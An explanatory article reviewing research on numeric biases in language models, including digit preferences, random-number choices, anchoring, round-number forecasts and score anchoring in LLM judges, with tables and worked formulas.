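The researchers also looked for the source of the preference inside the models. They scored how strongly each neuron, a single unit in the network, promotes each digit. Each digit's total score closely tracked its frequency in the OLMo text, with a correlation of 0.95, though across only ten digits. Then, whenever the model was writing a digit, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1. On one task, this cut the share of 1s in Mistral 7B's output from 22% to 11%.

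However, accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points across the 16 combinations of model and task. On one task, switching off the neurons corrected 3.5% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers but raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points, so it must have turned about 2.3% from right to wrong. The neurons clearly affect how often a model writes a 1, but the preference seems to explain few of the models' mistakes. The researchers also don't claim to have shown that the training text caused the preference. Showing that would require training models on text with different digit frequencies.

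### Choosing a random number

Digit frequencies cannot explain which numbers models choose when a user asks for a random one. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, 75,600 times in total. If the models had just written common digits, they would often have answered 1, but with few exceptions they avoided it. They most often chose 3 when the range was 1 to 5, 7 when it was 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 when it was 1 to 100.

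People have some of the same favorites. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passersby for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. In their survey and three earlier studies combined, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7. They argued that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous. They guessed that 7 looks spontaneous because it is not at either end of the range or in the middle, and is neither even nor a multiple of 3.

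*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* investigates whether models acquire such habits before or after post-training. It compares 15 base models with their assistants, using exact probabilities instead of repeated samples. For each number, it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell the number by the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the probability of 1 would include every answer that begins with 1, such as 17.

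The table shows how much probability the models gave to certain numbers, relative to an even spread. A value of 1 means no preference. The figures are medians, and the rows for multiples of 10 leave out the last number in the range.

| | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10, base models | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of 10, assistants | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| First and last numbers, base models | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
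| First and last numbers, assistants | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, while assistants almost never did. Both avoided the ends of the range, but the assistants did so almost completely. Some favorite numbers were already present before post-training. On a range of 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 for 11 of the 16 base models.

All 15 assistants spread their choices less evenly than their base models did, but they did not converge on one number. On a range of 1 to 30, the probability of 17 rose from 3% in the base version of Gemma 3 4B to more than 99.9% in the assistant. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B chose 17 most often, but 99% of the assistant's choices were 15.

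The assistants may be reproducing a human habit when they avoid round numbers. The study found no counterpart in the human research it cites, but Coronado-Blázquez describes an informal survey of 200,000 people by the YouTube channel Veritasium, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. Post-training may teach models to imitate people who are trying to look random, but the study did not examine the post-training data, so it cannot show where the habit came from.

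The prompts may account for part of the difference. Assistants were instructed to give a random number, while base models continued a pattern from two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9. A base model might treat such a list as the output of a computer program, which would have no bias against 50. The study also covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

A model's bias can vary by language, which is another hint that training text matters. At the most random sampling setting, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 from the range 1 to 10 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese. Differences in how people write about numbers in the two languages could explain this, but so could differences in the amount of training text or in post-training.

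Assistants avoid round numbers when asked for a random number. This complicates the simplest explanation for their round confidence ratings, that models write round numbers because those tokens are common in text. People make this distinction too, and someone who says a drive takes 20 minutes may well say 37 when asked for a random number. A model could have learned from text which numbers people use in which situations. Asking base models and the assistants trained from them the same confidence questions would show whether the clustering at round numbers appears in pretraining or later.

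### Similar numbers, different processes

People and models may choose the same number for different reasons. The assistants' choices only partly matched Kubovy and Psotka's account. They avoided the ends of the range and, on a range of 1 to 100, mostly leaned toward odd numbers. But they did not clearly avoid the middle, and on a range of 1 to 5 they chose the midpoint, 3, most often.

Coronado-Blázquez tested several models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that wrote out its reasoning before answering. It considered real-world methods such as rolling dice or flipping coins in about 60% of cases, and using the digits of pi in about 10%. It often appeared to settle on one number and then gave another. In one case the reasoning ended with 53, but the final answer was completely different. The reasoning therefore doesn't reliably explain the answers. It also doesn't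 support the idea, which the answers alone might suggest, that the model chose numbers that looked random to it, as people perhaps do.

### Swapping the instruction data

The study of random choice compared models before and after post-training but could not vary pretraining and post-training independently. Itzhak and colleagues did this in the swap experiment described earlier, using two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and two sets of instruction data, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each model on each set three times with different random seeds. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases and measured the distance between the models' lists of scores.

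| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. But even when grouped by pretrained model, models from different groups were only about 12% farther apart than models from the same group.

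The experiment also shows why a bias absent from a base model may still depend on pretraining. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero. After their original instruction tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of T5 still scored above zero and most versions of OLMo still scored below it. Instruction tuning brought out the bias, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Models' tendency to avoid round numbers when choosing at random might have developed in a similar way.

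The result concerns the overall pattern across 32 biases, so it's harder to draw conclusions about any single one, including anchoring. Chance also affected the scores considerably, and some biases were near zero with one random seed but much larger with another. When the researchers averaged the three runs that used a model's original instruction data, the scores correlated at only 0.49 with those of the original OLMo assistant and 0.59 with those of the original T5 assistant.

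### Confidence and resistance to anchors

Several studies have found anchoring in base models, so it does not require post-training. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) examines what makes a model resist an anchor, comparing the effects of confidence and accuracy. The study tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each as a base model, an instruction-tuned assistant, and a distilled version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

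One of Owusu and Feldman's 50 questions was how old Gandhi was when he died. The prompt either began with a slot machine stopping on 64 or 79, or did not mention a slot machine. The models assigned probabilities to nine possible answers between 64 and 79. Owusu and Feldman defined confidence as the highest probability a model gave any answer when the prompt had no anchor. This differs from stated confidence, which the model writes out. They measured the anchor's effect as the share of probability that moved between answers.

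More confident models shifted less. Each standard deviation of added confidence was associated with about 4 percentage points less probability moving. After accounting for confidence, accuracy made no detectable difference, so confidently wrong models resisted the anchor about as well as confidently right ones.

Some of the link between confidence and resistance to anchors may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor reduces the log-odds of the leading answer by 0.5. If that answer starts at 50%, it falls to about 38%, a loss of 12 points. If it starts at 95%, it falls to about 92%, a loss of only 3 points. The shift in log-odds is the same, but the more confident model appears more resistant. Confident models therefore need not have any special defense against anchors, though low confidence is still just as useful as a warning sign.

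The finding about accuracy is also limited because the nine answers to each question covered a narrow range, so a model could not be very inaccurate. For example, Gandhi died at 78, and the worst option, 64, is only 18% too low. Larger errors might have changed the result.

Post-training affected how well confidence predicted resistance. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the models, confidence predicted resistance well for the assistants and distilled models but not for the base models. Within each base model, more confident answers tended to shift less, though the evidence for Qwen was weak. Pooling may have hidden this pattern because the two base models were confident on different scales, so the same probability meant different things in each.

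High anchors moved more probability than low ones. In the assistants, high anchors pulled the average answer toward themselves on 78% to 86% of questions, while low anchors did so on only 50% to 64%, not much better than chance. In the base models, both kinds did so on at least 92% of questions. Post-training therefore seems to have made the response to low anchors more erratic, though the study does not explain why.

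People are also easier to anchor when they are unsure, but models may not have learned the tendency from them. Relying more on other numbers when unsure is often sensible, as the weighted average described earlier implies. A model could learn this habit from text in which earlier numbers usually help to predict later ones, even if the people who wrote the text never anchored on irrelevant numbers.

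### Tracing an anchor through the network

Researchers have to look at the computation inside a model to find out how an anchor changes its answer. Each layer of the models in these studies contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each token. The output of each component can feed into many later ones. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* searches for the connections that carry an anchor's effect.

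The researchers first turned 100 questions into multiple-choice form, with nine lettered options that included the true answer and both anchors. Each anchored prompt mentioned a slot machine and had a matching control prompt, in which a string of Xs replaced the anchor number. The two prompts had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could compare the model's internal values position by position.

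To measure the anchor's effect as a single number, they then took the model's score for the correct letter, before its conversion into a probability, and subtracted the score for the anchor's letter. If the correct answer leads by 3 points with the control prompt and by 1 point with the anchored prompt, the anchor has reduced that lead by 2 points. The lead shrank on average in all four models, two base models and their assistant versions.

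Next, they ranked the connections by multiplying how much each one's signal differed between the two prompts by how sensitive the lead was to that signal. A connection ranks low if it has no effect on the answer or if the anchor doesn't change it. Because sensitivity can vary between the two prompts, the best version of the method averages it over several points between them.

The ranking is only an estimate, so the researchers tested it. They ran the control prompt, left the top-ranked connections unchanged, and replaced all the other signals with those from the anchored prompt. If the lead in the example recovered from 1 point to 2.8, the connections would account for 1.8 of the 2 points, or 90% of the effect.

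The best method for connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a measure that approaches 1 when a few connections recover most of the anchor's effect. The equivalent method for whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend on particular routes through the network rather than on a few components that are biased in themselves.

High and low anchors affected answers through much the same connections. Within each model, about two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Post-training changed which connections mattered more than switching between high and low anchors did. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the low anchor's effect, while the top 5% from the Qwen assistant recovered only 29%. Post-training also strengthened anchoring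 in Qwen, but in Llama it strengthened the effect of low anchors and weakened that of high ones.

This is good evidence about how these models process an anchor in a multiple-choice question, but it doesn't show why training produced those routes. The routes may also help the models in other ways, such as by bringing relevant numbers from the prompt into the answer.

### Where in the network?

Huang and colleagues studied the same problem layer by layer. They took ten SynAnchors questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had shown anchoring and ran the model on a normal prompt, on a corrupted one, and then on the corrupted prompt with some of the internal values from the normal run restored. If restoring the values at one token and layer brings back the original response, those values matter to that response.

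The anchor mattered only before the middle layers, and even there no more than ordinary words such as the subject of the question. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" hardly mattered. This counts against the idea that anchoring comes mainly from the model making its estimate consistent with its first reply, although ten questions are too few to rule it out.

Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect, but that may be too strong. Attention heads copy information from one token to later ones, so the values stored at the anchor may stop mattering once other tokens have received its information. The effect could then continue through those tokens in the later layers. The study of connections also found that the important connections started mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

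### Editing one neuron

If a few connections can carry an anchor's effect, a single neuron might change the number a model gives. Huang and Liu (2026) tested this with random choices by Qwen3 4B in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. In response to one request for an integer from 1 to 30, the model gave 17 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%. Just before the model answered, the researchers increased one neuron's activation, the value it passes on. The probability of 17 fell to 49% and that of 15 rose to 51%, and the answer changed from 17 to 15.

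Both answers begin with a 1, and the edit had ended by the time the model processed that digit and generated the next. But the edit had changed values that the model stores for each token and uses later. When Huang and Liu restored the original values, the answer returned to 17. The second digit can therefore depend on the model's internal state before the first digit, as well as on the first digit itself.

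However, the researchers had picked this prompt because the answer changed. The same edit shifted the odds from 17 toward 15 on all 18 prompts they tried, but none of the others switched from 17 to 15. On a typical prompt, one of the two numbers was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the other, so a small shift in the odds didn't change the answer.

The neuron also seems to explain little of the model's normal behavior. Huang and Liu replaced its activation with the value it had under a different instruction, such as a request to choose uniformly. On average, this hardly moved the model's choices toward those it made under the other instruction. Changing a neuron can therefore change an answer even if that neuron is not why the model normally gives it. This may also be true of the neurons that favor the digit 1. Huang and Liu do not establish how the model came to prefer 17.

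### Which explanation fits which bias?

Pretraining is the best-supported source of anchoring, because base models already anchor. Post-training changes how strong the effect is and which connections carry it. The idea that models learned to anchor from people's mistakes is still conjecture, since they could have learned it from ordinary text in which earlier numbers are relevant.

Models' handling of round numbers needs different explanations for different tasks. There is fairly strong evidence, at least for small models, that avoidance of round numbers in random choices appears after post-training. For estimates and stated confidence, the likeliest source is human text, where people round for good reasons, but no experiment here has tested this. The excess of small digits is a separate pattern, and the evidence linking it to training text is that the two match closely.

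The origin of scale insensitivity is less clear. The one base model in Marks and Vollberg's study gave flat ratings, which suggests that post-training is not necessary for the bias. The way models represent numbers cannot fully explain it, because two assistants' ratings became much less flat when the amounts appeared together.

Researchers have not yet established that language models show the left-digit effect, so any explanation of it is premature. If models do show it, two plausible sources are their digit-by-digit representation of numbers and the many prices ending in 99 in training text.

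## What do these biases mean for models that forecast?

Forecasts are useful for measuring how much these biases reduce accuracy, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Models also now forecast well enough for small errors to matter. On standard questions, such as whether a company will file to go public by March, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people.

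ForecastBench is a benchmark that gives models 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with old human forecasts, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts.

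The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that problem by giving bots and a team of ten professionals the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

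The leading forecasting systems search for news and often combine several models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

### How much does rounding cost?

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored about 0.135.

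Suppose the right probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong number. That penalty depends only on the distance between *p* and *q*, so the penalty for reporting 5% instead of 2% is 0.03², or 0.0009, the same as for reporting 55% instead of 52%.

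The logarithmic score treats the two errors very differently. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and lower is again better. The expected cost of reporting *p* is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

| Right probability | Reported probability | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 55% | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
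| 2% | 5% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 2% | 0% | 0.0004 | infinite |

The logarithmic score responds to ratios, and 5% is two and a half times 2%. This relative error is more relevant to someone deciding how much to pay for insurance. In the bottom row, rounding 2% down to zero is the smallest of the three errors on the Brier score but the worst possible one on the logarithmic score, because the event may still happen.

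A model that rounds whole percentages to the nearest multiple of 5 changes each one by zero, one or two points. If the last digits are evenly spread, this adds an average of 0.0002 to the Brier score. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a gap a hundred times as large, 0.020, between superforecasters and GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. The 0.0002 figure may be too high, because it assumes that the discarded digits were informative, and the evidence from stated confidence suggests that they carry only a little information.

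Rounding matters more when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, as many are. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. Half of the questions had a market price within five points of 0% or 100%. A model that rounds to the nearest 5 would turn 1% and 2% into 0% and 3% and 4% into 5%, so its forecasts would give almost no way to tell a small risk from one several times as large. This rounding would barely change the Brier score, so a developer who tunes a model on that score has little reason to fix it.

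### Asking the model to avoid the bias

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to avoid the bias. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 instructions, each added to a plain request for a probability, on 100 ForecastBench questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. One instruction was not to favor round numbers unnecessarily, and another was not to let initial values or assumptions influence the prediction.

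| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Avoid anchoring | +0.001 |
| Avoid round numbers | +0.011 |
| Update a starting probability step by step with Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, then pick the best | +0.033 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. The result for round numbers would have been significant in a single test (p ≈ 0.04), but with 37 instructions tested, one or two such results are likely by chance. In a simpler analysis, the changes were +0.007 for round numbers and −0.005 for anchoring, and neither was significant.

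Rounding affects the score too little to explain the change of 0.011. If it adds about 0.0002, a model that stopped rounding altogether could gain only about that much. Either the apparent harm is noise, or the instruction changed more than the last digit of the forecasts.

The instruction about anchoring had little to correct, because the prompts did not include a misleading number. It did move the forecasts closer to 50%. They were 11.9 percentage points away on average, compared with 13.4 for the plain request, and no other instruction kept them closer. It may also have discouraged a useful habit. Good forecasters often choose an anchor deliberately by starting from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and then adjusting. The two instructions at the top of the table call for a similar approach. Both helped significantly in the simpler analysis, although the main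 analysis could not distinguish their benefit from chance.

All four models date from 2024 and had no access to news. Their Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.23 were not much better than always answering 50%. A stronger model might respond differently. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, none of the prompts reliably improved the forecasts, and one written by superforecasters made them worse.

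### Calculating the forecast instead of asking for it

A developer can also change how the system arrives at a number without changing the prompt. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, used GPT-4o's probabilities for every candidate answer instead of the one answer it wrote. Their forecast is the average of the candidates weighted by those probabilities, calculated like the expected score in the essay example. If a model has a 0.6 probability of writing 5%, 0.3 of writing 2% and 0.1 of writing 10%, it will usually write 5%, but the weighted average is 4.6%. The spread of the candidates, here about 2.2 points, measures uncertainty.

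Soru and Marshall's system scored 0.186 on 72 forecasts, and GPT-4o by itself scored 0.236. This 0.05 improvement can't all be attributed to averaging, because the system also used recent news and trends drawn from about 45,000 articles and adjusted its answers with a correction fitted to other forecasts whose outcomes were known. Undoing rounding to the nearest 5 could improve the score by at most 0.0006, so nearly all of the improvement must have another source. Averaging may have contributed more than that where GPT-4o gave very different answers to the same question, but only a comparison of the system with and without averaging would show how much.

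Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, go further and never ask the model for a final probability. Their system first sets a base rate, from historical data if possible and otherwise by asking the model before it has seen any evidence. It then shows the model each piece of evidence on its own and asks how strongly that piece supports or opposes each possible answer. Fixed code turns these judgments into numbers and combines them with the base rate.

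For questions where several answers may be true, for example, strong support means that the evidence is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely to appear if the answer is true as if it is false. Leaving out LEAP's adjustments for reliability, a base rate of 10% then changes as follows:

- At the start, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11.
- One strongly supportive article raises them to 0.11 × 5.7 ≈ 0.63, a probability of 39%.
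- A second raises them to 0.63 × 5.7 ≈ 3.6, a probability of 78%.

The second article should count only if it adds something. If both repeat the same press release, the code keeps one of them.

This design should limit anchoring within the evidence, since a striking figure in one article can't affect how the model reads the next. The forecast also comes from a formula, so there is no reason for it to be a round number. But the model still makes a coarse judgment when it chooses among a few labels, such as strong support or strong opposition. Chen and colleagues did not test for either bias directly, so their results show only whether the forecasts improved overall.

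Compared with giving the model all the evidence at once, LEAP clearly lowered the Brier scores of GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.20 Fast, helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a little, and made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2. More than half of the 347 tasks were adapted from tests of web research, in which the model had to find an answer that already existed.

On 60 tasks that Chen and colleagues examined more closely with GPT-5.4 mini, the score fell from 0.269 with the ordinary method to 0.206 with LEAP (lower is better). The ordinary method scored 0.250 when it had the same base rate and about as many tokens, so most of the gain came from how LEAP handles the evidence. But without a base rate, LEAP scored 0.281, which was worse than the ordinary method. The starting number therefore mattered a great deal, as it seemed to in the experiment on prompts.

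### When the anchor is a market price

Forecasters often see a number that deserves weight, such as the price on a prediction market. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 36 cents, traders collectively put the event's chance at about 36%. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some important areas.

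On one of its leaderboards, ForecastBench includes the market's estimate in the prompt. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the market's, and the two were identical on 26 of 122 questions. If the estimate had been a random number from a wheel of fortune, following it this closely would be a severe case of anchoring.

Here it was close to the best the model could do. ForecastBench gives its baseline models the same questions with and without the price. Dominus compared the results using the benchmark's Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

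| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Seeing the price greatly improved the models' forecasts, but they would have done even better by copying it, because their adjustments made the number worse on average. These models gave a good number too little weight, which is the opposite of anchoring as people usually describe it.

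Most specialized systems did no better. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the market price ForecastBench supplied. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and the best AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. The superforecasters had seen market prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. A system that only copies prices could still improve on the one in the prompt, which was ten days old by the time forecasts were due.

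The earlier formula for combining a model's own estimate *m* with another number *a*, (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*, helps to explain how much weight a price deserves. If the two have independent errors, the best weight on *a* is

*w* = *m*'s squared error / (*m*'s squared error + *a*'s squared error).

Suppose the model is typically off by 20 percentage points and the market by 10. Then *w* is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. An anchoring index of 0.8 would be ideal, and an index of 0.4 would mean the model gave the market too little weight.

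Anchoring also causes trouble when someone averages several forecasts. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel, but an error in a shared anchor does not. If ten models are each off by 20 points independently, averaging their forecasts removes some of that error, but if all ten anchor on the same market price, any error in that price carries into the average.

| Method | Typical error |
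|---|---|
| One model by itself | 20 points |
| The market by itself | 10 points |
| One model that gives the price a weight of 0.8 | 8.9 points |
| Average of ten such models | 8.1 points |
| Average of ten models that never saw the price | 6.3 points |
| That average, combined once with the price | 5.3 points |

Each model's forecast improves when it follows the market price, but the group then loses most of the benefit of having ten models. Collecting the forecasts first and adding the price at the end, giving it a weight of about 0.29, works better. Real models learn from similar text and make similar mistakes, so the advantage would be smaller in practice. Asking one model for several estimates at once raises the same concern, because later estimates may anchor on the first.

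Independence also matters when testing a forecaster. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots could not copy them. A model that is given a market price may score well by doing little more than repeating it, so Bastani and colleagues consider the leaderboard without prices a better guide to models' own ability. Traders also need independent forecasts, because a forecast that repeats the market price gives them no reason to trade.

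Averaging more forecasts doesn't guarantee a better result, even without a shared anchor. In the spring 2026 tournament, the best bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Wilson reports that in the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

### Does a longer deadline raise the probability?

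Scale insensitivity can harm a forecast more than rounding does. The neglected quantity is often time, so a model may give an event nearly the same probability of happening within a month as within a year.

A steady 2% risk each month adds up to about 22% over a year. A model that estimates the monthly risk correctly but forecasts 5% for the year adds 0.027 to its expected Brier score. That is more than a hundred times the average increase from rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points, and more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

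Only some probabilities should rise with time, so a test has to use the right kind of question. Among ForecastBench's examples, the chance that a human sets foot on Mars can only grow with a later deadline. The chance that the swimmer Summer McIntosh still holds a particular world record should shrink with a later date. The chance that expected inflation will be higher on a given date than it is today could be close to even, however far away the date is.

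For events like the Mars landing, the minimum requirement is the one described earlier, that a later deadline never gets a lower probability. Soru and Marshall suggest adding checks of this logical kind to their system, which already ensures that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different candidates winning the same election, don't add up to more than 100%. But a model that answers 10% for June and 10% for December would pass. A stricter check converts each answer into a monthly risk,

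monthly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*),

where *P* is the probability of the event within *T* months. Answers of 5% for one month and 15% for a year imply monthly risks of 5% and 1.3%. That might be sensible before a vote scheduled for next week, when most of the risk comes early. Without such a reason, it suggests that the model has neglected the deadline.

The questions should go into separate conversations. As with the ratings of sums of money, a model that sees both deadlines could make its answers consistent but be no more sensitive to the deadline when it gets only one question, which is how most people ask.

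The studies of accuracy offer only indirect evidence. In one prompt, Schoenegger and colleagues told models to divide the period before the deadline into parts, estimate the chance for each and consider how the chances compound. The prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.008, a statistically insignificant change. But the questions all resolved within weeks, and some covered a single week, so neglecting the deadline was unlikely to do much harm.

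Chen and colleagues compared forecasts made 7, 30 and 60 days ahead. LEAP's advantage over simply asking the model grew with the horizon, and its advantage in avoiding overconfidence rose from 13 to 23 percentage points. They explain that the model, when simply asked, kept committing firmly to one answer even as the evidence became more indirect. That would fit a model that gives too little weight to time, but each horizon had its own questions, which may have differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of time, a researcher would have to keep the question the same and change only the date.

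## What do these biases mean for models that grade work?

A grade usually can't be checked against an outcome the way a forecast can, so a biased model can go unnoticed as long as its grades look reasonable. How much harm the bias does depends on how people use the grades.

### When a shift changes the result

Suppose a judge marks five essays from 0 to 5, and an essay needs at least 4.0 to pass. The marks below are invented.

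| Essay | Unbiased mark | Every mark 0.5 lower | Only A and B 0.5 lower | Every mark pulled halfway to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| B | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| D | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| E | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Essays that pass | A, B, C | A | A, C | None |

Lowering every mark by the same amount keeps the essays in the same order. That does no harm if the marks only decide which essay wins a prize, but it makes B and C fail. If only A and B lose half a point, perhaps because they are resubmissions and the judge can see their old marks, C also overtakes B. Pulling every mark toward the middle also affects the essays unevenly, since A loses 0.9 and E only 0.1, but better essays still get higher marks. Rounding can also create ties, as with the essay grades described earlier that clustered on multiples of 5.

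Correlation with human marks is a common measure of how well a model grades, but it cannot detect when a model marks all work too high or too low by the same amount. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on those of Amazon's Nova Lite.

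If a judge is uniformly harsh, adding a constant to its marks corrects the bias. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), raising every mark by one level increased one judge's exact agreement with human raters from 13.4% to 50.4%. Sunkavalli tried the same correction on Nova Lite, estimating the constant from 100 essays with human marks. The share of essays that wrongly failed fell to 10%, but 16% now wrongly passed. Much of the disagreement therefore varied from essay to essay, so a constant could not remove it.

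Trained human graders differ much less in harshness than models do. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each marked. The two people's average marks differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 models covered 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will naturally cover a wider range than two, but by a fairer measure of spread the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

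A new version of the same model can also mark differently. The average mark fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so a school that upgraded halfway through the year would see its students' marks fall even if their writing had not changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a new judge may also rank the work differently or make fewer distinctions.

### An earlier score in the prompt

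Some automated systems send work back for revision until a judge accepts it, and the old score may stay in the prompt when the judge sees the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests whether that score affects the next one. The researchers created 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight other models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark.

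The researchers gave each judge every text with three different prompts. The first contained only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. The second added a note that the text was a revision, and the third also added an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was drawn at random from 0 to 3.99, always below the pass mark, because accepted work would not be reviewed again. The researchers ran every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings, making 192,000 calls in total, and got 185,271 usable scores.

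The texts never changed and the prior scores were random, so an independent judge would have given the same average mark in every condition. The table compares the prompts that included a prior score with those with no note.

| Judge | Change in average mark | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
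| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave significantly lower marks, though the evidence was borderline for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, and its apparent rise in acceptance could easily be noise. Claude's drop varied a lot between tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.14 points.

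The size of the shift in marks is a poor guide to how many decisions it changes. Gemma's marks fell by much less than Llama 3.2 3B's, but its acceptance rate fell by more. A small shift can cause many texts to fail if their marks are just above 4.0.

The effect also varied by kind of work. Averaged over the judges, marks fell by 0.05 for code review and by about 0.3 for each of the other three kinds. In a real system, only revised work would come with an old score, so it would be at a disadvantage against first submissions, as A and B are in the example.

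### A pull or a penalty?

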